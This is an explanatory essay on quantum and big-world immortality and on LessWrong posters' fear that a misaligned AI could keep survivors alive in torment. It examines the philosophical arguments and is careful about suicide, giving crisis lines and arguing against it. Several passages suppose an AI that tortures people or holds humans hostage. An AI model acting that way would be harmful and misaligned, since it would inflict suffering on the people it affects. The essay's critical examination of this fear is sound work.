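# Quantum immortality and the fear of AI catastrophe on LessWrong

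## What are people afraid of, and how does their argument run?

Anyone who finds these ideas frightening or is thinking about suicide can talk to someone now by calling or texting 988 in the United States or Canada, calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom or Ireland, or calling the local emergency number elsewhere.

Quantum immortality is the claim that you should always expect to find yourself alive, because some branch of reality always contains a surviving you. It began as a curiosity in the philosophy of physics. A few people on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the dangers of artificial intelligence, fear that it means an AI catastrophe might kill nearly everyone else but leave them alive and suffering, with no way out. Many of the best-known defenders of the underlying physics deny that it implies immortality, and the fear also depends on other doubtful steps.

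### The ideas behind the fear

Quantum mechanics describes a particle, or in principle a cat, by a wave function, which can combine several outcomes. On the textbook account, a measurement makes the wave function collapse at random to one of them. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed that it never collapses. His proposal grew into the many-worlds interpretation, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch. The branches are histories into which the world divides, and they do not interact. After a quantum coin toss, a person in one branch has seen heads and a person in another has seen tails, and both remember the same life up to the toss.

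The theory gives each branch a number, its amplitude, and the squared size of that number is the branch's measure. If two branches have amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, their measures are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1, and someone who repeats the experiment many times should see the first outcome in about 36 percent of the runs. Measure therefore serves as probability. It also multiplies along a history, so a person who meets three dangers in a row and survives each in only a thousandth of the measure is alive afterward in a billionth of it. This fraction shrinks with every further danger but need never reach zero, and quantum immortality depends on this.

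Big-world immortality is the same claim without the quantum mechanics. In a large enough universe, every arrangement of matter that makes up a person recurs somewhere, so distant copies of you exist, and some of them survive whatever kills you here. In *Forever and Again*, the life-extension researcher Alexey Turchin (2018) grouped the two versions as "multiverse immortality." They differ in what you must count as yourself. In *Quantum Immortality*, an essay that applies the idea to AI risk, Miller and Turchin call the quantum version path-dependent and the big-world version state-dependent. A survivor in another branch developed from your actual past, whereas a copy in a remote galaxy merely happens to be in the same state as you. Turchin grants that someone who thinks survival requires an unbroken causal chain can accept the first version but must reject the second.

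Quantum torment, the feared result of quantum immortality, is indefinite survival in a damaged or painful state. The researcher Max Daniel introduced the term "s-risk" in 2017 for a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering there has been on Earth. People who post their worries on the forum usually use the term much more narrowly, to mean their own prolonged torture by an AI.

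### The argument, step by step

No single post sets out the whole argument. Pieced together from several, it runs like this:

1. Some version of me survives anything.
2. I will experience being that version.
3. After an AI catastrophe, the surviving versions are mostly in terrible situations.
4. So the catastrophe is worse for me than death, and death is no escape.

The first premise is about physics or cosmology. Turchin states it by dividing a life into observer-moments, single moments of conscious experience lasting perhaps a few tens of milliseconds, and writes O(I, t) for the one that observer I has at time t. Immortality then means that for every O(I, t) there is at least one O(I, t+1), so no moment is the last. Turchin admits that this definition also assumes that the existence of a next moment somewhere is enough to make *me* immortal, and he notes that most objections attack this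 assumption.

LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantum Immortality*, last updated in June 2013, states the second premise under that name. According to the entry, nobody can experience nonexistence, so you will always experience the life of a "you" who survives, however unlikely that survival becomes. The philosopher David Lewis had put the idea more carefully: "The experience of being dead should never be expected to any degree at all." *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a philosophy blog post that quotes Lewis, suggests the obvious reply that a person can simply fail to expect any further experiences. Believers in many-worlds are split on the premise. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, counts the physicist Max Tegmark among those who accept it. He lists as opponents the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace, who hold that a branching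 world gives you no more reason to expect survival than a single world governed by chance.

A commenter on *If MWI is correct, should we expect to experience Quantum Torment?* (2012), where MWI stands for "many-worlds interpretation", asked why endless survival should be painful. The commenter argued that if some branch prolongs every agony, some branch also prolongs every hot shower. The asker replied that a person enjoying a shower has a next moment whether or not the shower goes on, while a person on the point of death has a next moment only in branches where the dying is drawn out. This answer is fair as far as it goes, but it assumes the second premise and that the drawn-out branches stay painful.

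The third premise brings in the AI, and it works by changing what one divides by. Suppose a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, causes a catastrophe, and cut the measure that follows into a million equal shares. Say that you are dead in 999,990 of them, a captive in nine and safe in one. The ordinary chance of captivity is nine in a million. Someone who accepts the second premise throws out every share that has no living you in it and works with the rest:

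P(captive, given alive) = 0.000009 / 0.00001 = 0.9

A remote possibility has become a 90 percent expectation. But these numbers are invented, and nobody has evidence that the survivors would divide nine to one in that direction rather than the other. Conditioning on survival cannot supply the ratio, because it only scales up the probabilities in whatever ratio one assumes.

*The Quantum Immortality Argument Against Suicide*, an essay online by March 2026, keeps the first two premises but reverses the third. According to its own notice, a language model wrote it, and the forum's moderators delisted it for that reason. It argues that an AI that kills everybody leaves nobody to experience the result, so a believer in quantum immortality should expect to end up in a timeline where things went well. A commenter asked what rules out a timeline that stays bad indefinitely. The reply was that nothing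 directly does, but that an AI that does not care about people seems a likelier failure than one that keeps them alive and miserable.

The conclusion needs both the second and third premises. Without the second, the suffering survivors make up only a tiny share of the measure. Without the third, there may be survivors, but there is no reason to think they are worse off than anyone else.

### What the askers wrote

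Five question posts, the first from November 2012 and the latest from February 2025, touch on some part of this argument. No worried question from 2026 is known. The five posts describe different fears, so an answer to one may not help with another.

Two of them are about dying, with AI at most in the background. The 2012 asker reasoned that death is usually a slow decline, so immortality by branching would mean "constant degradation and suffering" for a very long time, perhaps forever. The post does not mention AI. The asker was terrified, did not want kind lies, and wanted to know how likely quantum torment was. The 74-comment discussion under the post shows how firmly someone can believe the second premise. The asker conceded that one should expect to die in the same sense that one expects to lose the lottery, but still expected to live through millennia of dying.

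*Looking for answers about quantum immortality*, apparently from September 2019, came from someone who had been reading about quantum torment and had found Turchin's paper. The asker quoted a long passage, asked whether such scenarios were far-fetched speculation or whether AI theorists took them seriously, and hoped to hear from a physicist who believed in many-worlds. The asker was alarmed partly because a published article had seriously considered the idea. Later in the thread, they said they did not find AI superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, very plausible. Telling them that AI will probably turn out well would not have addressed their worry, which was about an ordinary death.

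In two other posts, the AI is the source of the fear, and quantum immortality enters late, as a reason that death might not be an escape. *How likely is it that AI will torture us until the end of time?*, which mentions GPT-4 and so dates from 2023 or later, describes a fear that a superintelligence would torment humanity forever. It offers several possible motives: malice, a goal of maximizing suffering, or the use of humans as hostages against a kinder AI. None of these depends on many-worlds. The argument multiplies probability by harm, so even a one-in-a-billion chance outweighs everything else if the harm is bad enough. In the discussion, the asker also reached a larger figure, 25 percent, by multiplying a 50 percent chance that language models suffer by a 50 percent chance that they would then want revenge. Both 50 percent figures reflect ignorance rather than evidence, and the calculation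 omits the further steps in which people lose control of such a system and it chooses torture. Quantum immortality appears in this post only as an objection to the idea that death would be an escape, and the asker set that objection aside because everyone eventually dies and so faces the same prospect anyway.

*If AI starts to end the world, is suicide a good idea?* gives the objection more weight. Its author had once thought that dying early would at least rule out the risk of torture, but came to doubt this because of quantum immortality and the possibility that an AI might resurrect people. The author found not knowing what to do more distressing than having a grim plan. Replies to both posts argued against suicide, and the fear itself provides no case for it. If the first two premises are true, death is not an escape, and if they are false, only a remote speculation about what some future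 AI might do remains, which is no reason for anyone to die.

*What are the surviving worlds like?* (2025) has a different mood. It allows that humanity might be doomed and asks what the branches that still have people in them look like. Perhaps the arms race over AI stopped, or a lucky researcher found a way to make powerful systems safe. The post briefly mentions a worse possibility, with dread, and carries the forum's tag for s-risks. But it never names quantum immortality or says that the author expects to be one of the survivors. It takes up the subject of the third premise but not the second, which may be why it reads as curiosity. One of the two answers was a guess that some other disaster, such as a nuclear war, had set technology back before AI could destroy humanity.

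Five posts in a little over twelve years show that the worry recurs, but we can't tell from them how common it is. People post a question like this because it troubles them, and most readers of the forum never post one, though some of them may share the fear.

### From Lewis's lecture to the forum

The idea that branching might protect an observer from death predates all of these posts. Turchin thinks Everett probably saw it first but never said so in public, and he credits Hans Moravec, Bruno Marchal and Euan Squires with proposing it between 1988 and 1994, before Tegmark popularized it in 1998. In those early discussions, the observer either died instantly and painlessly or survived unharmed.

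Lewis concluded that a believer in many-worlds should mostly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death," in a passage quoted in the blog post *Many worlds*. He made the argument in "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", a lecture he gave in Australia in June 2001 in honor of the philosopher Jack Smart. A journal published it in 2004, after Lewis's death, according to a University of Manchester page on his work. He reasoned that real illnesses and accidents seldom kill instantly. Among the branches where somebody survives a grave illness, those with lasting damage may well outweigh those with a full recovery, so the damaged branches dominate once the ones where the person died are discarded. The next illness then starts from that damaged state, and the harm accumulates. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019), a philosophy paper, describes Lewis's survivor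 as lonely as well as ill, and traces the problem to the question of which future person counts as you.

Lewis's warning applies only if collapse never happens, and in the same lecture he tentatively favored a rival theory in which collapses are real. *Many worlds* also repeats a story that the no-collapse hypothesis terrified him. The story is hearsay from the writer Colin Bruce, who heard it from people who had worked with Lewis. If it is true, Lewis was an early example of someone with the fear this section describes.

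In 2012 the philosopher István Aranyosi summed up Lewis's point as "the prospect of eternal quantum torment" and argued that it was mistaken. The first LessWrong asker used nearly the same phrase that November without citing anyone, so it is unclear whether the idea came from the philosophers. The 2019 asker clearly got it from them, because the post copies a passage from a preprint of *Forever and Again*. In that passage, Turchin quotes Aranyosi's summary of Lewis and adds that, if the theory is true and no technological rescue is on the way, "everyone will experience his own personal hell." He also gives his opinion that such a state is unlikely to last for millennia, and three of Aranyosi's reasons for comfort, including that a badly damaged brain is less able to suffer.

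Turchin also applies the argument to AI. He writes that a world in which an AI decides to torture people forever has a low initial probability, but could be among the likeliest ways of surviving almost eternally in human form. He concludes that multiverse immortality "subjectively increases the s-risks connected with AI." This is a published statement of the third premise, but Turchin hedges it with "could be" and doesn't estimate what share of the surviving worlds would be like this. The person who asked about it in 2019 quotes Turchin at length but stops just before this short paragraph.

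## Does a branching or very large universe mean that you cannot experience death?

A branching or very large universe probably does not mean that you cannot experience death. Many leading defenders of the many-worlds interpretation think that even if some version of you survives every danger, you should expect to die, just as you would if there were only one world. The opposing view is hard to refute outright, partly because the two sides mean different things by "expect."

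### Does some version of you always survive?

The first premise is the easier one to grant, but it is unproven. The quantum version requires that the wave function never collapses, and no experiment has settled whether it does. The big-world version requires a universe large enough to contain copies of you. A brain of finite size can be in only finitely many states, so each state should recur somewhere in an endless and varied universe. Turchin cites Tegmark's estimate that, if space is infinite, the nearest exact copy of you is about 10^(10^29) meters away, but he admits that the evidence for such a universe is indirect. Copies alone are also not enough, because every fatal situation must have a possible escape. In his example, the pilot of a spacecraft falling into the Sun survives only if, say, an alien ship turns up or the whole scene was a dream.

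Accepting the first premise alone commits you to little. Even in a single world governed by chance, you have a tiny probability of surviving almost anything. Many-worlds replaces that probability with a tiny measure, and you need the second premise to get from there to an expectation of survival.

### The case for expecting to survive

In Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat ends up alive in one branch and dead in another. Lewis asked what the cat should expect to experience. According to a University of Manchester summary of his lecture, he answered that the cat should ignore the branches in which it is dead and base its expectations on the rest. On this reasoning, the cat should be confident of surviving, and so should we. You can divide your expectations between the results of a coin toss because a version of you sees each one, but no version of you is there to see an outcome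 in which you die. Tegmark reached the same conclusion for an idealized case.

Turchin adds that "death" can mean either that a body stops working, which other people can see, or that a person's own experience ends. He argues that because nobody can observe their own nonexistence, other people's deaths do not prove that you will ever experience an end. He compares a person to a book in an infinite library. If one copy disappears, the book still exists as long as another copy does.

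O'Brien gives the most careful version. He separates the question "What should I expect to happen in the future?" from "In which future(s) should I expect to find myself?" Every branch is relevant to the first question, including those in which you die. The second is conditional, like asking what kind of home you could provide if you had a child. Futures in which you have no child are irrelevant to that question, and O'Brien thinks futures without you are likewise irrelevant to where you should expect to find yourself. On this reading, a believer in quantum immortality can accept all the physics and the usual probabilities.

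General anesthesia does not refute this argument, though it is a popular objection. A commenter in the 2019 thread argued that anesthesia should be impossible if nobody can pass into an unconscious branch. But the argument requires only some later moment of experience, and a patient has one on waking up.

### The intensity rule

Another commenter in that thread told the worried asker that a paper they had linked contained the right answer, which it called the "intensity rule," but then rejected it. The commenter wrote that quantum tunneling could turn your furniture into a hungry tiger, with or without many-worlds. They argued that people ignore this possibility because its amplitude is so small, and should treat freakish survival the same way.

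The commenter didn't name the paper, but it was almost certainly Lewis's lecture. Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat* (2003), credits Lewis with the term "intensities" for what physicists usually call measure. Lewis complained that believers in many-worlds could not justify the rule that you should match your expectations to the measures of the branches, which fits the commenter's description. Papineau replied that nobody has justified matching expectations to chances in a single world either. In *David Lewis and Schrödinger’s Cat* (2004), he also argued that many-worlds explains probability better than the orthodox picture does.

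Lewis's case for immortality requires changing this rule when death is possible, so that the branches in which you survive together count for 100 percent. According to O'Brien, Papineau thought this change was unmotivated.

Counting branches instead of weighing them by measure would make ordinary probability meaningless. Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, describes the reasoning of people who count: if there are infinitely many versions of you and only one in 100 million survives, infinitely many are still left, so you have lost nothing. By the same reasoning, an outcome with a measure of 0.36 and one with a measure of 0.64 would each occur in infinitely many branches, and you could no longer say which was likelier. Physicists who believe in many-worlds need measure to explain their experimental results, so they can't ignore it when the subject is death.

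### The case against

Papineau calls the mistake "premature renormalization." After surviving a danger, a person can be certain that they survived, but it doesn't follow that they should have been certain beforehand, when, say, half of the measure led to death. Papineau also considers the idea that a future without experiences has no value, good or bad, and so can be left out of the decision. He answers that if a future with your experiences is valuable, one without them is worse. Besides, if empty futures didn't count, people in a single world could ignore the risk of death too, and nobody thinks they should. O'Brien reports that Wallace makes a similar point, but replies that it overlooks a difference between the two cases, since only many-worlds guarantees that somebody survives.

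That guarantee matters less if the survivor's good luck does nothing for the versions who die, as Carroll argues in a passage O'Brien summarizes. All the branches that follow from the present are equally real, so the ones in which you die are as much your future as the others. After the split, your successors are different people, so if one wins a million dollars, that is no consolation to another who has lost a bet.

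Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, bases the objection on the claim that the amount of consciousness in a branch is proportional to the branch's measure. He argues that when a person dies in half of the measure, the total amount of their consciousness falls by half. The amount in the surviving branches does not increase, because events in one branch do not affect another. He considers this equivalent, for all practical purposes, to a 50 percent chance of death. Mallah had long avoided writing about quantum immortality for fear of spreading the idea, and decided to publish only because it had become common.

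Mallah argues that believing otherwise requires two assumptions, that a consciousness follows one track at random and that only tracks that continue are available to it. Nothing in the physics supports either assumption. He also argues that if the surviving half contained as much consciousness as the whole did before, then a harmless measurement, which leaves a living observer in both halves, would double the amount of consciousness. That amount would keep growing throughout your life, and you should be surprised not to find yourself very old.

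This is a strong reply to anyone who imagines a self that jumps from dying branches into living ones. It is weaker against O'Brien, who doesn't rely on such a jump and asks only what a successor would experience if there is one. Mallah grants that no set of desires is objectively correct, so he can't prove that you must care about your total measure. He reports that the believers he talked to did care about it and had confused measure with probability.

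Neither side considers quantum immortality a reason for suicide, which is the most important point for anyone in distress. Mallah thinks that dying is a real loss even in a branching world. Turchin thinks that quantum immortality is one of the strongest arguments against suicide.

### Living from 110 to 210

Suppose that a person aged 110 has an even chance of surviving each further year. To reach 210, they must survive 100 such years in a row:

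(1/2)^100 = 2^-100 ≈ 7.9 × 10^-31

Both sides accept a figure of about 8 in 10^31 for a person of 110 reaching 210. An opponent of quantum immortality treats this figure as a probability. On that view, reaching 210 is as likely as tossing 100 heads in a row, and the person should expect to die long before then.

A believer divides the measure of the branches in which you reach 210, which is 2^-100, by the measure of the branches in which anyone is there to experience being 210. Both are the same number, so the result is 1, and the believer concludes that you should expect to reach 210 and, by the same division, 310 and 1,010. But any number divided by itself is 1, so the result is the same whatever the odds of survival. Even in a single world, it is certain that if you are alive at 210, then you are alive at 210. Many-worlds adds that somebody at 210 will definitely remember having been you.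 An opponent can agree with that and still point out that almost none of your future leads there.

A third way to use the number is to weight each completed year after age 110 by its measure. This gives the endless series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which adds up to one year. The years after age 210 contribute 2^-100 of a year, or about 2.5 × 10^-23 seconds.

The commenter who invoked the intensity rule argued similarly that most of the observer-moments of your life, weighted by measure, lie within a few decades of now, so when you find yourself existing, you will almost always be in an ordinary human lifespan. Someone asked why that should matter, arguing that as you grow older than people normally do, you run out of high-measure worlds in which you are alive, so from your own point of view you are likely to end up very old in a low-measure one.

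Mallah turns the commenter's point into a formal argument. If an endless old age followed normal life with undiminished measure, ordinary years would be a vanishing share of all your experience, and you would have zero probability of finding yourself in one. You are in one, so there is no such old age. Tegmark accepted a version of this, and wrote that if the argument for immortality were flawless, "I should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet." Turchin answers this kind of reasoning by saying that you know how old you are. You are therefore not a random draw from all the moments of your life, and you cannot infer what comes next from the low measure of the later ones.

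Turchin and the challenger are partly right. Mallah rules out an old age that keeps its full measure, but he allows an endless tail that shrinks as fast as the one in the example. And a person of 110 can infer little about the next year from the fact that most of life came earlier. The comfort has to come from the intensity rule, which gives that person a one-half chance of dying within the year. Someone who expects to continue along a single thread can also ask which thread it will be. All but 8 parts in 10^31 of this person's measure at 110 belongs to threads that stop before 210. The believer calls these threads irrelevant because they stop, but the dispute is about whether stopping makes them irrelevant.

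### Why gradual dying is different

Tegmark accepts the argument in an idealized case but doesn't expect to live forever, because consciousness would have to end all at once. Bruce quotes him as saying that most accidents and common causes of death don't meet his conditions. Tegmark wrote that real dying passes through "a whole continuum of states of progressively decreasing self-awareness."

Gradual dying fails the condition because the person always has a next, slightly dimmer moment of experience. The believer discards only branches with no experience in them, so the dimmer ones remain. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 999 parts in 1,000 of a dying person's measure lead to a dimmer moment and one part leads to a sudden recovery. By their own method, the believer should be 99.9 percent confident of growing dimmer, and the same holds at the next step. They should therefore expect to fade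 out, rather than to deteriorate forever just short of death as Lewis warned. Wallace, in Bruce's account, makes the same point about space instead of time. Consciousness depends on a large group of brain cells, and smaller and smaller parts of the group can carry on until consciousness has, for practical purposes, gone.

Mallah agrees with Tegmark's conclusion but not his reasoning. In Mallah's view, a fading version of you takes nothing away from the versions that are fully awake, and you are mortal because the measure of those versions keeps shrinking. If you reject the second premise, that is the better explanation. But Tegmark's point is more useful against someone who accepts the premise, because it relies only on what that person already believes. Its weakness is that if there is a last moment of faint awareness, the believer can apply the method once more, leaving only recoveries.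 Tegmark's argument requires that awareness fade without a sharp final moment, or become so slight that little of the person remains to be continued. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to be sure of either.

### What does it cost to reject quantum immortality?

O'Brien's paper, accepted by the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2025, is the most developed recent defense of quantum immortality. He concedes that one can reasonably reject it, but argues that "austere" believers in many-worlds such as Carroll and Wallace, who want their picture of reality to include very little besides the wave function, would have to give up a lot to do so.

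The first drawback concerns evidence. Papineau says that surviving against enormous odds would not give you a reason to believe in many-worlds. Many-worlds guarantees that there is a survivor, but it does not make it any likelier that the survivor is you. O'Brien notes that the philosopher Roger White uses the same reasoning about fine-tuning, the apparent fact that the constants of physics are just right for life. Some people explain fine-tuning by supposing that there are many universes with different constants. White objects that other universes don't make it any likelier that this one suits life. O'Brien concludes that anyone who accepts Papineau's argument should also give up the multiverse explanation of fine-tuning, which Carroll, Wallace and Papineau himself have all treated as viable.

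The second problem concerns identity. Once the danger has passed, "I" can refer only to the survivor, so "I survived" is trivially true. For Papineau's "me" to add information, there must be some further fact about who I am, beyond my body and my psychology. Lewis's account of identity supplies one. On his view, there were two people all along who shared a past, and each was always going to end up on a particular branch. If that is right, you may already be the one who dies, and your fear of death is ordinary. Lewis's theory of identity therefore supports the opponents of the conclusion he drew about the cat. Austere believers dislike the theory because no observation could detect the extra fact.

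O'Brien says that, for the future, opponents must either accept Lewis's account or hold, as a basic truth about rationality, that people should care about every branch, including those in which they no longer exist. If they refuse both, in his view, there is no fact of the matter about whether to expect survival. He then argues that people would come to find immortalism easier to live with. He imagines a society discovering that it has relied for decades on a technology that, according to the society's best theory, should have destroyed it at any moment. The fear wears off, and most people come to believe they will always survive.

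These drawbacks are less serious than they look. Mallah thinks survival could count as evidence for many-worlds in special cases, and he accepts the multiverse explanation of fine-tuning, but he still denies that you should expect to survive the next danger. O'Brien himself concedes that the two questions could have different answers. Whenever they avoid a fatal risk, most people already follow the rule that you should care about futures without you. The story of the society describes only how survivors would feel, since no one else is left in it, and O'Brien acknowledges that most of their counterparts are dead.

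O'Brien also limits his paper to cases in which death follows the branching immediately, before anyone has time to learn their fate. He makes no claim about death from illness, injury or old age, which is how most people die and what most of the people asking feared.

### Which future person is you?

A commenter under the LessWrong post *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* made another argument against the second premise. The commenter argued that "you" is a label people put on things, and that no physical fact determines which future person it belongs to. Suppose there are 100 copies of you, and most of the memories of 99 of them are slowly replaced with a pig's. Should you expect a 99 percent chance of turning into a pig, or a 100 percent chance of staying human? If you choose the pig, the process could continue until the pig had become a bacterium and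 then a rock, and you can't expect to experience being a rock. If you choose the human, you have to say how much memory loss is too much. The physical facts are the same whichever answer you give.

Turchin replied by separating two kinds of identity. Informational identity is sameness of memory, which one can in principle measure, and continuous identity is the succession of one moment after another, which he regards as an objective process. He thinks that nobody can solve the problem of identity without first understanding consciousness. He later said that however hard he tries to become Britney Spears, he will still find himself sitting at his table. The commenter answered that if Turchin did become her, with all her memories and none of his own, he would never notice. The commenter also admitted to being confused about why, if there is no objective measure of experience, we find ourselves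 in a world where quantum probabilities hold.

If the commenter is right, the second premise is one way of applying the word "I" rather than a discovery about what will happen to you, and a frightened person doesn't have to adopt it. But nobody can prove the premise false either. Turchin suggested a credence of about 0.5 that some form of multiverse immortality is true. He reached this figure by pairing three theories of identity with three kinds of universe and finding that immortality follows in six of the nine combinations. He calls the numbers arbitrary, and they are, because counting combinations doesn't show how likely each one is.

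### Do the objections reach big-world immortality?

Mallah first applies the measure objection to a big world. He imagines identical people on many distant planets, all facing a danger that kills half of them. Each is a separate human being, and the survivors gain nothing from the others' deaths. If the universe is infinite, he compares densities of copies instead of numbers. He argues that densities must matter. If they didn't, a typical observer would be more likely to have formed by chance than to have evolved, since chance can produce a greater variety of minds, though far fewer copies of each.

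Turchin replies that as a dying mind loses information, it becomes identical to other simplified minds that used to be different people. Forgetting one bit doubles the number of matches, so forgetting 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, would offset all 100 halvings between ages 110 and 210. This reply works mainly in a big world, and just as many people would still die. Turchin also recognizes the absurd implication that losing memories would give someone a larger share of the universe.

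Brains die gradually, which counts against both versions. Doubt about which future person is "you" counts more against the big-world version, because its distant copies have no causal link to you. If wave functions collapse, only the quantum version fails, because a large enough universe would still contain copies of you.

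## If some version of you always survived, would an AI catastrophe make your future worse?

Suppose quantum immortality is true. An AI catastrophe would then be worse for you than death only if the versions of you who survived it were mostly in torment, and nobody has evidence that they would be. Leaving out the futures in which you die raises the chances of torment and of every good future by the same factor. However, believers disagree about when to leave those futures out, and one of their views makes this argument much less reassuring.

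### Counting only the futures in which you survive

Take three possible futures, with invented figures. In 10 percent of the measure, AI goes well and you have a good life. In 0.1 percent, an AI keeps you alive in torment. In the other 89.9 percent, you die. A believer in quantum immortality throws out the 89.9 percent and divides what is left by 10.1 percent:

P(torment, given alive) = 0.001 / 0.101 ≈ 0.01

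P(good life, given alive) = 0.1 / 0.101 ≈ 0.99

The chance of torment has risen from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent, which a frightened person is likely to notice, but the chance of a good future has risen from 10 percent to about 99 percent. A good future is still 100 times as likely as torment. Someone who starts from nine captive survivors for every safe one gets a far bleaker answer, but only because that ratio leaves out every future without a catastrophe.

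Turchin came to a similar view in 2025. He wrote that unless you can already see the catastrophe happening, you are more likely to survive in a world where AI is aligned with what people want or where nobody built it. He thinks these worlds make up a larger share of your future than the ones with extreme suffering, though he gives no figures. Not all of them would be pleasant, since a nuclear war might be why nobody built AI.

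The balance can change once a catastrophe is visibly under way, because most of the good futures were ones in which it never began. Nobody has real figures for this case, but if futures in which someone stops the AI or rescues you make up 1 percent of the original measure, they still outweigh the torment by ten to one. If they make up only 0.01 percent, the torment outweighs them by ten to one.

A commenter asked Turchin whether an immortal would end up suffering anyway, once the universe had run down. Turchin thought this was a danger and offered some very speculative ways to avoid it. But the universe will run down with or without an AI catastrophe, so this is no reason to fear the catastrophe in particular.

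### When should a believer leave out the futures in which they die?

The calculation above applies the condition of survival once, looking back from the end. A puzzle from Turchin and Miller (2025) shows why that matters. In it, someone thinks AI will probably kill everyone but also believes in quantum immortality, so they are sure they will survive and wonder what the reason will be.

In the LessWrong version of the puzzle, there is a 10 percent chance that the danger was overrated, in which case people survive without any luck. If the danger is real, survival depends on quantum luck, with odds of 1 in 128, the same as seven heads in a row. Ordinary conditioning gives most of the credit to the danger having been overrated:

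P(danger overrated, given alive) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 0.93

So a believer could go from 10 percent to 93 percent confidence that AI is fairly safe, just by being sure of surviving. This is odd, because the puzzle assumes that the danger, unlike the result of a coin toss, is the same in every branch. Turchin and Miller compare the problem to guessing a digit of pi. Expecting to be alive tomorrow shouldn't make you any surer that you guessed right.

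They consider three responses. A believer can give up on estimating the cause of survival, accept the strange prediction, or posit a "future anthropic shadow," in which events that will help you survive are already appearing. Their example is a growing risk of war over Taiwan, which would cut the supply of AI chips and slow AI development. They prefer to take this idea seriously because they find the alternatives unsatisfactory, but admit they haven't shown how it could work.

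A commenter defended the 93 percent. If many people went through such a puzzle, outsiders who checked the survivors would find that about 93 percent had survived because of the settled fact and the rest by luck. The commenter agreed that the right figure beforehand was still 10 percent.

Another commenter objected that quantum immortality would act only when you were about to die. The usual odds apply until then, so you have a 90 percent chance of living in a world where the danger is real, and in that world you survive by luck, perhaps in a terrible state. This is a better account of what quantum immortality claims. Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, and a believer thinks their survival is certain under both. The 93 percent figure assumes the ordinary odds of survival, which the believer rejects.

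Turchin calls this a serious counterargument, but he thinks it has a drawback. It makes your chances depend on how you reached your present state, even when no outside observer could detect the difference. If a machine makes ten copies of you at once, each has the same claim to be you. If it makes each copy from the previous one, Turchin calculates that your chance of being the last is 1 in 1,024. The commenter saw nothing strange in that. If one bag holds a red ball, another holds 1,000 blue ones, and a coin toss decides which bag you draw from, you have a 50 percent chance of drawing red, however many blue balls there are.

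The objection removes most of the comfort from the three invented futures. You have a 10 percent chance of a good life and a 90 percent chance of entering a catastrophe. If everyone who survives the catastrophe is in torment, a believer who discards deaths only as they happen should expect torment with 90 percent confidence, not 1 percent. Turchin's later writing makes the same distinction. He thinks that quantum immortality would keep you among the survivors, probably badly injured, if you are whoever continues your own past, but that worlds without the danger count for more if you are anyone sufficiently similar to you.

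The 90 percent figure assumes that the survivors are all in torment. Whether they would be depends on who would survive an AI catastrophe and why.

### Would a catastrophe leave any version of you alive?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky regards many-worlds as obviously true but is still pessimistic about humanity's survival. A LessWrong commenter explained that when the world branches, outside specially arranged cases, people usually survive in both branches or die in both. If AI is like that, a catastrophe that happens at all will happen in almost every branch, and quantum chance will leave hardly any survivors, whether suffering or not.

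An optimist in the same discussion replied that tiny differences between branches grow over time, so the branches may differ greatly by the time someone builds a very powerful AI. In some, the AI might happen to start out in a way that makes it safe, or the first safety method people try might work.

Another commenter gave an example of how rare an event can be and still happen in some branches, on the many-worlds interpretation. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a given bit of computer memory with a probability of 10^-12, and a calculation fails only if 20 pieces of protected data go wrong, each of which requires ten bits to flip. That takes 200 flips, so the chance of failure is 10^-2400. All the world's computers together would produce such an error about once in 10^2370 years.

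The reply that AI would kill you in nearly every branch comforts only people who already reject quantum immortality. They can weigh futures by measure and ignore the rare branches where they survive. The worried person accepts the second premise, which makes any surviving branch count, however small its measure.

How widely AI outcomes vary between branches also depends on when the branches separated. One pessimist considered a population that comes nowhere near solving AI safety, and guessed that the branches in which those same people survive anyway have a measure far below 2^-75 (about 3 parts in 10^23). Branches that split off earlier would do better, and he thought the point of no return might lie weeks, months or years before the end. Nobody knows how much of the disagreement about AI reflects real variety among branches. When a forecaster gives humanity a 10 percent chance of survival,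 most of that uncertainty may concern how hard the problem is, which could be the same in every branch.

### What would a survivor's life be like?

In 2025 Turchin listed six ways in which someone might find themselves alive after an AI had begun killing people:

- The AI stops or misses them, and they live on in the ruins, perhaps with a few others.
- The AI keeps them for experiments or as something to bargain with if it meets aliens. Turchin thinks that life could be good in this case.
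- The AI keeps many people alive and makes them suffer.
- Something unexpected saves them. Aliens might arrive, or they might wake from a simulation, or a friendly AI elsewhere might bring them back.
- They merge with the AI.
- They were already living in a simulation that a hostile AI had made and that it fails to shut down completely.

Only one of these is deliberate torment. Turchin doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is, so the chance of torment could be higher or lower than one in six. He argues that you would be more likely to find yourself in a large group of survivors than a small one, because a large group contains more people you could be. He guesses that about half of the people would still be alive around you at first, though the group might shrink quickly afterward.

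A commenter in the 2019 thread was more hopeful, arguing that if you are alive in a million years, you will most probably have got there by the route that needs the fewest and smallest miracles. Someone who stays on the verge of death needs a new miracle every year, while someone who recovers needs only one.

Invented figures illustrate how strong this effect can be. Suppose a badly injured person has a 50 percent chance of surviving each year. The chance of a full recovery is only one in a billion, but a recovered person has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each year. After 30 years, the injured and recovered survivors have roughly equal measures. After 100 years, the recovered survivors have about 10^21 times the measure of the injured ones. Turchin similarly doubts that such a state would last for millennia, because strange rescues come to dominate as ordinary survival becomes less likely.

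This reply works if you ask who will be alive at a distant date. It is weaker for a believer who excludes deaths one year at a time, because they compare only the possibilities for the coming year. With the figures above, an injured survivor would then expect to still be injured next year. The reply also assumes that staying alive in a bad state takes repeated luck. An AI that wanted to keep someone alive could make their survival routine, so the reply is a better answer to Lewis's picture of endless natural decline than to the fear of an AI captor.

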